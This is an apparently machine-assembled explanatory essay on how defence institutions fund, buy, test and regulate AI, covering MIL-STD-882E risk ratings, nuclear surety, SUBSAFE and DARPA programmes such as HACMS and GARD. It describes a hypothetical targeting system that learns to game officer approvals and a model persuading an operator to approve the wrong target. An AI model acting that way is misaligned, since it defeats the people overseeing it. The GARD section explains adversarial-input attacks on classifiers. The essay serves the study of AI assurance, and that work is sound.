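# The role of defence and military institutions in developing safe and controllable AI

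## What defence bodies do with AI and what "safe and controllable" means

Defence institutions are the ministries, armed forces, laboratories and research agencies that a state uses to prepare for and fight wars. They now use artificial intelligence (AI) routinely, from personnel offices to targeting staffs. AI has no agreed definition. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a binding UK Ministry of Defence directive also known as JSP 936, loosely defines it as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do so.

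Private companies build most of the advanced models that militaries now use. Defence institutions still strongly influence whether those models are safe, because they decide what to pay for, what to accept from suppliers, where to deploy the models and who may switch them off.

### Five activities

Defence institutions fund AI research, buy AI systems, test them, use them and set rules for them.

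The best-known funder of research is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays companies and universities to work on problems the armed forces expect to face. In Britain, as part of an AI research project, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) helped to make a set of cards that project teams can use to discuss the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles. One card introduces the directive *JSP 936*. In the European Union, staff from defence ministries and arms makers wrote the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) as a starting point for further research projects.

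The most prominent buyer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the US government has called the Department of War since September 2025. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, the Pentagon awarded as much as $800 million to four AI developers: OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Buying affects safety because a customer can demand evidence before it pays, but the customer must be able to judge that evidence. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that it takes specialists to tell whether an AI product works as intended, and that faster procurement does not by itself provide them.

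The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of major systems with real users, and other offices also run tests. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon cleared OpenAI's ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security testing. Security testing normally checks whether intruders can get in and data can get out, so different tests are needed to check whether the answers are right.

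Both the armed forces and their civilian staff use AI. U.S. Pacific Command is one of three regional commands working with the Pentagon's AI office on a new targeting aid, Agent Network. AI is used far more widely for office work. More than 2 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), though this count measures little beyond reach. BGR reports that in the portal's early months, some users praised it for memos and slides, while others doubted that it could do much more.

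The UK Ministry of Defence is a good example of a defence body that sets rules for AI. Its JSP 936 applies to every British defence project that includes AI, and the ministry has since described it as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely. In the cover note, officials called it an "aiming point" because many of the tools that teams needed to comply were still in development.

One ministry can do all five things at once, so the people who write the rules may work for the same organisation as the people who want the system quickly. This arrangement is easiest to study in the United States, Britain and NATO, which publish the most. Much less information is public about China.

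### Three kinds of system

A narrow trained classifier only sorts its inputs into categories, so when it makes a mistake, it puts an input in the wrong category. The military example is software that detects and identifies objects in surveillance imagery. People label thousands of pictures ("tank", "lorry", "nothing"), and engineers train the software until its labels match the human ones.

A general-purpose model can do many tasks it was not specifically built for. Most are large language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of text and can summarise, translate, draft and write code. The Department of War announced in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that Google's Gemini for Government was the first such model on GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok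 followed on 31 August 2026. The typical mistake these models make is a false statement that sounds credible, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that such statements can mislead people into poor decisions.

An agent is a model joined to tools and memory so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. An operator supplies a goal, and the model chooses a step, such as querying a database. A tool carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next one. An early mistake therefore feeds into every later step. The paper also distinguishes the model and the agent from the deployed system, which includes the agents, their operators and the organisation around them, and which can behave badly even when the model behaves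 well.

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, issued in June 2026, describes Agent Network, whose AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Simpler agents are already common. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* presents a tool that lets any of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel build an agent without writing code. Personnel had used it to make more than 100,000 agents by July 2026, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

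Real products combine these kinds. An agent may use a classifier to read an image and a language model to write up the result.

### Why nobody can check a neural network line by line

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. An air-defence program might contain a rule that treats any object above a certain speed, with no friendly identification signal, as a threat. An engineer can read that rule, follow what happens before and after it, and find any fault. In 1991, a timing error in the human-readable code of an American Patriot missile battery caused it to miss an incoming Scud, and 28 soldiers died at Dhahran.

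Most current AI systems are neural networks, which contain no such rules. A network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers that engineers call parameters or weights. An image enters as a grid of brightness values. Each unit in the network multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function, f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. The results become the inputs to the next layer of units, and so on, until the last layer produces a score for "tank" and a score for "lorry".

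At first the weights are random and the scores are useless. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct label, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this a huge number of times. After training, the network may label tanks very well, but it contains no explicit definition of a tank, and usually no single weight represents a turret or a track.

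An engineer can inspect every weight in a network and still not know how it will handle an image unlike those in its training data. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, reports that the largest networks can have trillions of parameters. Researchers can sometimes find and suppress the parts of a model associated with a particular behaviour, but they are far from understanding the whole model.

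Another difficulty is that machine-learning models pick up correlations, not causes, as the international commission GC REAIM explains in *Responsible by Design* (2025). If most of the missile launchers in the training pictures stood beside trees, the network may have learned partly to recognise trees. It would then do well on similar pictures but could miss a launcher in the desert.

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be impossible to explain an individual decision in human terms, and instead relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. This is reasonable but limited, because tests only show behaviour on chosen inputs, and Richard and colleagues stress that such observation is always incomplete.

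### What the words mean

British defence standards define "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. A weapon is meant to do harm, so the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes the military effect a commander intends from harm that nobody should accept, such as killing the wrong people.

Reliability means that a system does what its users need, to an agreed standard, in the conditions it was designed for. The ministry does not require every output to be predictable, or expect a system to be free of errors even in those conditions. The guidance card *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development* uses the term slightly more broadly, to mean consistent and predictable operation under varied and possibly extreme conditions, which overlaps with the next term.

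Robustness is a system's ability to respond appropriately to inputs it was not designed for, and nobody can list all such inputs beforehand. For example, a classifier trained on summer photographs might respond appropriately to a snowy image by reporting low confidence and passing the image to a person.

CNAS uses "alignment" to mean ensuring that an AI system pursues the intended objectives. A misaligned system pursues some other objective. This differs from unreliability, which usually decreases as a system becomes more capable. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things becomes better at finding them as its capability grows. It may also perform well in tests if the wrong objective and the right one produce the same behaviour there.

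A system is controllable if the people responsible for it can direct it, limit it, correct it and stop it. British policy uses a related idea, "meaningful human control", and parts of JSP 936 turn it into practical requirements. Teams must limit a system's behaviour, for instance by area, time or function. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable limits, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

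### One system, seen both ways

A hypothetical AI system analyses drone footage and sensor reports, lists vehicles it classifies as enemy launchers, and sends each one to an officer, who approves or rejects it as a target.

Suppose that 97 of every 100 vehicles on the list really are launchers, so the system is reliable by that measure. A ceasefire then comes into force in one valley. The staff want to exclude the valley, but the software has no setting for this and the supplier needs a week to add one. The system still makes 60 proposals an hour, and one officer can properly check only 12 of them because each check takes five minutes. The commander has lost control of the list, even though it is as accurate as it was before the ceasefire.

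The system could instead let the staff draw a boundary on the map, drop a category of target or pause everything with one button, with a list short enough to check. If 30 of every 100 proposals were civilian lorries, it would be controllable but unreliable. Its controls would prevent harm only if the officer noticed the lorries, which would require another source of information. JSP 936 recommends that teams identify such sources wherever AI gives advice to an operator.

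The same example illustrates the other two definitions. A robust system would flag the enemy's wooden decoys as uncertain instead of listing them with full confidence, as a brittle one would. Misalignment could arise if the developers trained the system to maximise the share of proposals that officers approve. It might then learn to put forward whatever tired officers approve without careful checking, and its approval rate would still look excellent.

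The real Agent Network is hard to place on this map. The Department of War states that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This establishes who has formal authority, but an outsider cannot tell from it how often the network's options are right or how easily a commander can see that one is wrong. Richard and colleagues caution that the presence of an operator does not prove oversight. The department promises rigorous testing, but its announcement contains no results.

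### A military's own reasons for caution and for risk

Militaries have their own reasons to want safe AI, because their own people are often the first to suffer when a system fails. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three service members on their own side. CNAS cites the case among those that drove decades of military investment in testing, though the Patriot did not use a neural network.

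The chain of command is another reason defence bodies want AI they can control. A commander gives orders through subordinates and answers for what they do. Software that pursues a different objective from the commander's, or that the staff cannot stop, breaks this arrangement much as a disobedient unit would. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that only humans can bear responsibility for the use of AI, and it requires each project to name the people responsible.

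International humanitarian law obliges armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, whatever tools they use. British teams must take legal advice at the start of an AI project. Armed forces also have a practical reason to make AI safe and controllable. A model becomes more useful as it gains access to more data and more command systems, and CNAS expects trust, more than capability, to become the limit on that access.

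Militaries also have reasons to accept risks that a hospital or a bank would refuse, because their enemies adapt and may field AI first. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said at the launch of GenAI.mil that there is no prize for second place. Graham reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament". But enemies are also a reason for caution, since they will look for the inputs that make a brittle system fail.

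Urgency also encourages militaries to accept imperfect systems. A robot that clears bombs imperfectly may still spare a soldier from doing it by hand, so waiting for a better one can lead to deaths. British policy allows trade-offs between ethical risk and operational effectiveness, provided that a named senior officer ensures the risks are identified and managed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 openly favours speed.

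Secrecy makes both judgements harder. GC REAIM notes that classification makes it harder to assess what an adversary's technology can do, so planners may have to assume the worst about its progress. Classification also limits who may examine a military's own systems. Where security prevents full visibility into a system, JSP 936 tells teams to find another way to understand it well enough to use it.

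## How defence sets an acceptable level of risk

Every weapon can hurt people unintentionally, so armed forces need a way to decide how much of that risk to tolerate. The main American method grew out of the ballistic missile programmes. In the early 1960s several Atlas and Titan missiles exploded in their silos. Aircraft engineers had traditionally flown a design, waited for something to break and then fixed it, but this approach was unsuitable for missiles full of volatile fuel. The US Air Force began requiring its contractors to look for dangers across the whole system before they built it. In 1969 the Pentagon made this practice a standard for all the services, MIL-STD-882.

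The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the fifth revision of the department's system safety standard. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists a version amended in September 2023 as current. Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the amendment added civilian harm to the standard's aims and definitions. The amendment followed a Pentagon plan that called for safety reviews of future weapons to cover features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch.

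### From a hazard to a signature

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning unintentional death, injury, damage or environmental harm. Engineers search for hazards in the hardware, the software, the people who operate them and the connections between them. They record each hazard in a tracking system that stays in use for the life of the weapon.

Suppose a stray electric current could ignite a missile's motor while a crew is loading the missile. Engineers first rate how severe the result could be. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal mishap could make someone miss at least a day's work, and a negligible one would cause less harm than that. Igniting the motor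 could kill someone, so this hazard is rated catastrophic.

The engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is. The levels have verbal definitions, and an appendix offers numbers for guidance. Severity and probability together give the level of risk:

| Probability of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
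| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If the engineers put the chance of ignition at 1 in 500 over the missile's life, the risk is High. They must then try to reduce it, and the standard ranks the ways of doing so. The best is a design that removes the hazard, such as an igniter that stray current cannot set off. Next come design changes that make the mishap rarer or milder, then protective devices, then warning devices, and last signs, procedures, training and protective clothing. For hazards that could kill, the Department of Defense advises against relying on that last group alone. A device that physically blocks the firing circuit might cut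 the chance to 1 in 100,000, which would lower the risk to Serious.

Someone must then accept the remaining risk before the missile goes near a crew. The Pentagon's acquisition rules have long reserved decisions to accept High risks for a service's top acquisition executive, and Serious risks for the executive who oversees a group of programmes. The programme manager may accept Medium and Low risks. A representative of the future users must also agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. Pentagon officials highly value approval before exposure. Hales reports that a working group considered 31 industry standards as possible replacements and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that one partly because it did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard.

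The method is crude in some ways. A probability means little without a stated unit of exposure, such as one firing, one flight hour or a whole service life. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a mishap per firing, for example, implies ten mishaps in 10,000 firings. The "Remote" category covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. The matrix also treats a mishap that kills one person the same as one that kills five hundred, because both count as catastrophic. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper that proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard, says that MIL-STD-882 gives little detail on which remedies suit which level of risk.

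The standard's most important feature for AI is its definition of acceptable risk as whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. It therefore sets no upper limit on risk. The standard requires engineers to document the risk and a named official to take responsibility for it, with higher risks going to more senior officials.

### How much control the software has

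Software does not fit the matrix well. A bolt wears out at a rate that engineers can estimate from thousands of similar bolts, but most software is written for one purpose and has no such history. The Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible mishap with the degree of control that the software has. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum amount of checking. For software whose failure could kill, the scheme works like this:

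| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no way for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | As above |
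| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that need completing by someone else, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | As above, without the code |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to prevent a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | None |

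A programme may skip some of this checking, but it must then record the gap as a risk. Unfinished work at index 1 counts as a High risk, and at index 3 as a Medium risk.

### One classifier, two labels

In one design, the software that picks out enemy launchers in drone footage steers a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. If the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, it could kill civilians, so the severity is catastrophic. Nobody can intervene once the dive begins, so the control category is 1. Together these give an index of 1, which means the developers must analyse everything down to the code. If they run out of time, the service's top acquisition executive has to accept a High risk.

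In the other design, the same network with the same weights sends its findings to an officer, who approves or rejects each target. No missile is fired if the officer does nothing, so the programme office could argue that nobody has to act to prevent a mishap, which would put the software in category 4. That category lowers the index to 3, removes the requirement to analyse the design and code, and lets the programme manager, rather than someone more senior, accept the risk of any unfinished work.

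This can be reasonable, because an officer with time and another source of information is a second barrier that the classifier's mistakes must get past to do harm. If the classifier is wrong in a fraction *e* of its proposals and the officer catches a fraction *c* of those mistakes, a fraction *e*(1 − *c*) of proposals become wrongful strikes. With *e* at 3 per cent and *c* at 90 per cent, that is 0.3 per cent, a tenth of the rate without the officer.

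The overloaded officer from the earlier example receives 60 proposals an hour and can properly check 12. In ten hours the classifier makes 600 proposals, of which about 18 are wrong. If the officer catches every mistake among the 120 checked proposals and approves the rest unread, about 14 mistakes still get through, compared with 18 in the autonomous version. Labelling the system advisory rests on the assumption that the officer will stop its mistakes, but in this case the officer stops only one in five. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when they have time.

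The standard contains good arguments against such a generous rating. An officer's check is a procedure, and procedures are in the weakest group of remedies. Category 3 also calls for several independent safeguards when information is used in critical decisions, and an officer who sees only the classifier's picture is hardly independent. A strict assessor would therefore refuse category 4. But the matrix allows the combination of category 4 and a catastrophic mishap, and a programme that is short of time has an obvious reason to use it. A better rule would give credit for the operator only when tests with real operators, at a realistic pace, show how many mistakes they catch.

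Even if the classifier were rated as autonomous, the extra work at index 1 would consist of analysing the design and the code, which would not expose a network that had learned to recognise trees instead of launchers. Assessors would learn more from examining the training data and testing the system where it will operate, but the standard's minimum tasks do not spell out this work for trained systems.

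The Department of Defense has called it "imperative" to develop system safety further for AI and autonomous systems. In a public briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard of that name, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if senior officials approved it. The briefing did not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern AI.

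### Nuclear weapons: always and never

Some hazards are so grave that the United States sets the acceptable level of risk centrally instead of leaving it to each programme. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president authorises its use and must never explode otherwise. Officials call the work of meeting both demands and keeping the weapons secure "nuclear surety". In 1968 the Pentagon required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash.

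The two demands conflict, because any lock that prevents an unauthorised explosion could also block an authorised one. One answer is the permissive action link, a switch inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable themselves after too many wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered these links for American weapons in Europe in 1962, when allied troops had close access to many of the bombs.

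Other devices guard against accidents. A "strong link" blocks the firing circuit until it receives a signal pattern that a short circuit or lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part that the weapon cannot detonate without, and it fails early in a fire. Designers choose the two so that the weak link fails before the strong link does and the damaged weapon stays inert.

No American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but some accidents came close. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs completed most of its arming steps. One simple switch prevented a catastrophe, according to a later assessment by a weapons engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for such components. The 1968 limits did not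 quickly make older weapons safer. The Air Force kept one type of nuclear missile without modern safety devices on its alert bombers until 1990.

A record of 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion is statistically consistent with a chance of explosion as high as about 9 per cent per accident. Confidence in the much lower official figures comes from engineering analysis of a few physical parts whose behaviour in heat, impact and electrical faults is well understood. A neural network has no equivalent part, so nobody can derive a one-in-a-million error rate from its weights, and demonstrating such a rate by testing alone would take millions of trials.

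The idea of a separate barrier carries over from nuclear weapons to AI. A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the code, whether or not the order is wise or the target lawful, and it works the same way however badly the rest of the weapon is damaged. Designers of an AI system can similarly put the release of a weapon behind a simple switch that the model cannot operate. The switch protects against a model that acts without permission, but does little if the model persuades a person to approve the wrong target. It also protects only that weapon, since anyone who steals a copy of the model can run it without the switch.

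### SUBSAFE: evidence for every joint

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Sea water then probably disabled electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice in the air lines seems to have stopped the crew from blowing water out of the ballast tanks. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers had used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14 per cent of those tested were below standard, and at that rate more than 400 joints on the submarine would have been below standard.

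The Navy created the SUBSAFE programme that December. It deliberately limited the programme's aim to keeping water out of the submarine and making sure that the crew can recover if water gets in. Everything that serves this aim lies inside a defined boundary, and for each part within it the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements, tests or observations that someone else can verify. A skilled welder's assurance that a joint is sound does not count. If workers later open a certified system, they must document what they did and recertify it.

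SUBSAFE also separates powers. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement without the approval of an independent technical authority, and a separate safety organisation audits both.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has since lost one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and training must have helped too, so not all of the improvement is due to SUBSAFE. However, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state admitted to falsifying strength tests on steel castings for submarines over about three decades, ending in 2017. The false results looked like objective evidence, and the audits missed them for years.

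Much of SUBSAFE would suit trained systems. A programme could demand verifiable records of the training data, the tests and the exact version of the weights. Any retraining could count as opening a certified system, so earlier evidence would not automatically apply to the retrained model. The independent technical authority needs no adapting and could, for example, make the final decision on whether the launcher classifier is category 3 or category 4.

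SUBSAFE's inspection methods carry over badly to AI. An ultrasonic test of a joint gives direct evidence about that joint, which will face the same water pressure tomorrow as it did today. A classifier's correct answer on one image gives much weaker evidence about its answer on the next, particularly when an enemy is choosing what the camera sees. SUBSAFE also depends on a defined boundary around what it covers. Engineers can draw one around a classifier with a single job, but not easily around a general-purpose model that thousands of staff use for tasks nobody listed beforehand.

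### The arms-race argument

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race is weakening this kind of discipline. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. Their argument starts with the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that engineers can measure a risk but society has to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

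No public body has set such a threshold for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and organisations devoted to "AI safety" have used their own judgement instead, and justify it by the need to stay ahead of China. Compared with losing to China, almost any accident rate looks tolerable. The two researchers find this ironic, because Starr and his colleagues developed their strict methods during a real nuclear arms race.

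Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use familiar safety terms for different practices, which they call "safety revisionism". In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The risk threshold comes first, and the case shows that the system meets it. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set the threshold. Other companies promise to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining the term. Similarly, "red-teaming" in AI usually means prompting a model to produce harmful outputs, with no particular military use in mind. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific design against specific requirements rather than testing vehicles in general. An official who reads "safety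 case" on a company's document may believe that the system has passed a familiar check when it has not.

One example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. It measured general capabilities instead of applying established safety methods, and when it ended, the Pentagon created a unit for rapid experimentation. Meanwhile, the US Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

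The criticism of safety cases is convincing, and anyone can check it by looking for the use and the threshold a given document refers to. The historical claim that the arms race displaced a democratic limit on military risk is weaker, because no such limit existed in that form. Starr's limit concerned civilian power stations. Officials set the thresholds for weapons largely among themselves, and MIL-STD-882 still defines acceptable risk as what the responsible official will accept. Khlaaf and Myers West show competitive pressure and loose vocabulary, and infer from these that the threshold was lowered. They do not document a programme whose managers formally accepted a higher risk because of China.

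They also go too far in treating alignment as a distraction from safety. The targeting system described earlier learned to propose whatever tired officers approve. A wrong objective like that could get people killed, so it belongs on the hazard list with the stray current. Alignment research might find it when traditional methods miss it. The research is misleading only when a company presents a general finding about a model as proof that a specific weapon is safe.

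### The risk of going without

Supporters of faster adoption reply that a commander who refuses an imperfect system may lose soldiers to an attack it would have stopped, whereas a civilian regulator can usually refuse a dangerous product without leaving the public worse off. The Patriot air-defence system missed a Scud and mistakenly fired at friendly aircraft, which shows the danger both of letting an attack through and of harming one's own side. Supporters therefore argue that a threshold that counts only the deaths a system causes will reject systems that save lives overall. MIL-STD-882 partly supports this argument, since it defines system safety as achieving acceptable risk within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time and cost.

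The principle is sound, but applying it requires numbers. Suppose ambushes kill ten soldiers a month. A new AI detector is expected to cut this to four, but its errors are expected to kill three civilians a month, for a total of seven deaths instead of ten. If the detector proves half as useful and its errors twice as common, seven soldiers and six civilians will die each month, which is three more deaths than without it. Only testing can show which case is real, so an urgent need for the detector does not justify skipping the tests.

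The sum also leaves out who bears the risk. The soldiers gain protection, while the civilians gain nothing and had no say. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations were especially prone to judge risk by the welfare of the whole and neglect the individual. The law of armed conflict does not let a commander simply trade civilian lives for soldiers' lives one for one. Militaries also usually have options besides fielding a system now or going without it forever, such as fielding a version limited to one area or one kind of target, or fielding the same system two months later with its worst faults fixed.

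The reply is strongest for equipment that protects people under attack, because a commander can count the attacks. It is weakest for software whose main benefit is keeping pace with a rival, because the danger of going without it depends on a forecast of the rival's progress. That forecast often relies on secret intelligence, and few people can challenge it.

Even where the reply succeeds, it does not justify calling a dangerous system safe. MIL-STD-882 already lets officials accept a High risk for a particular version of a system in a particular event, such as a trial or a first deployment. A wartime government can use that procedure for an untested classifier, and the official who signs knows that the risk is High and has to answer for it. If the government instead labels the same classifier advisory, or accepts a general benchmark score as its safety case, the classifier enters service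 just as fast, but its risk is recorded as Medium and a programme manager can accept it alone.

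## Safety research that defence agencies pay for

Analysing design and code, as MIL-STD-882 requires, reveals little about a trained network. Better methods have to come from research, and defence agencies have paid for some of it for more than a decade. Two of the main American funders are DARPA and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which does similar work for the intelligence agencies.

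### How a research agency works

These agencies do little research themselves. A programme manager, usually a scientist who joins for a few years, picks a problem, publishes a call for proposals and pays outside teams to work on it until a set date.

TrojAI, an IARPA programme on hidden sabotage in AI models, followed this pattern. IARPA announced it in February 2019, took proposals until July and began work in 2020. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four main contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. They competed at the same tasks on a public leaderboard. Four other organisations tested their work, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency.

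This arrangement suits research that companies neglect. The agency does not need a product to sell, and it can pay for work that may fail. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of an official contract notice, explains that DARPA will reimburse BAE Systems' costs because the research is too uncertain for a fixed price. CNAS argues that AI developers find it hard to move scarce staff and computing power to problems that may matter only later, because their valuations depend on visible signs that their models are the best.

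### HACMS: software with a proof

In 2013 a team of professional hackers working for DARPA quickly broke into the computer system of the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. From there they reached the flight controls. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could break in.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) set out to prevent cyberattacks with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. For example, if a program has room for radio messages of up to 256 bytes, a hacker might send a longer one so that the excess overwrites neighbouring memory with the hacker's own instructions. A tester can try many messages and still miss one that causes this. A proof can show that a program rejects every message longer than 256 bytes, and a computer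 checks each step of the proof.

In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher describes how researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter that all of them could use, and Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the helicopter, which only they could access. On the quadcopter, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code. They also split the software on its mission computer into partitions, so that someone who broke into one part could not reach the others. The helicopter's mission software ran on seL4, a small, formally verified program that controls what each part of a system can access. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, developed it. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* puts the cost of NICTA's project with Boeing and others at $18 million over four and a half years.

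DARPA gave the hackers six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter, and they failed. It then gave them access to the partition that ran the camera, and they could not break out of it. Finally, they attacked during a flight with two test pilots on board. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that this attack used rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attack disabled or corrupted some subsystems but did not affect flight safety, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

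The trial backed up a proof that covered far more cases than the hackers could try. The proof mattered because surviving a skilled attack does not show that no attack could succeed. However, the proof covers only the properties that someone has written down. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but cause a drone to fail.

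HACMS does not solve the problem of trained networks because of the same limit. Nobody can define "recognises a launcher" precisely enough to prove that a large network does it. But engineers can put the network in a partition and prove that it cannot reach the weapon's release mechanism. This is a software version of the simple switch described earlier and has the same limits.

HACMS ended years ago, and its tools are publicly available. DARPA has since applied them to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It says nobody has hacked the system yet, even in a public challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021.

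### GARD: inputs designed to deceive

A neural network can make a dangerous mistake even when its code has no bugs. DARPA (2019) gives the example of a stop sign that researchers had altered. A person could still read it easily, but a self-driving car's software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

The weighted sum inside a single unit of the network shows why small changes can have large effects. Suppose an attacker can change each brightness value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise the values with positive weights and lower the values with negative ones, which changes the sum by

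ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 10,000 pixels, weights that average 0.05 in size and an ε of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the sum changes by 5. That could easily change the label from "tank" to "lorry", though no pixel has changed by more than 1 per cent of the scale. For a whole network, the attacker uses a program to work out which changes to the input will most increase the error.

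An attacker on a battlefield can paint a vehicle or print a pattern on cloth, but usually cannot edit the digital image itself. Intel, which led one of the research teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, has demonstrated a T-shirt that confuses an AI system.

DARPA's programme on such attacks, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), sought defences that would work against broad categories of them. Adding correctly labelled manipulated images to the training data helps against the kind of manipulation the engineers chose, but an attacker can choose another. DARPA's *GARD* criticises the tests of the time as often too simple to show much about security. The programme therefore built Armory, a shared testbed on which researchers can run the same attacks against different defences in realistic scenarios.

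DARPA (2021) announced the public release of Armory and other resources. They include a toolbox for attacking and defending models, a set of images for studying printed patches that fool object detectors, and a collection of "test dummies", sample defences that researchers can learn from. IBM, Google Research, MITRE, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago helped make these resources.

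DARPA's public summary gives no figures for how much safer the new defences made any system, so GARD's clearest legacy is a better way to measure the problem. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists the tools as a resource, and *Armory-library* repackages the testbed for general users of machine learning.

### TrojAI: hidden triggers

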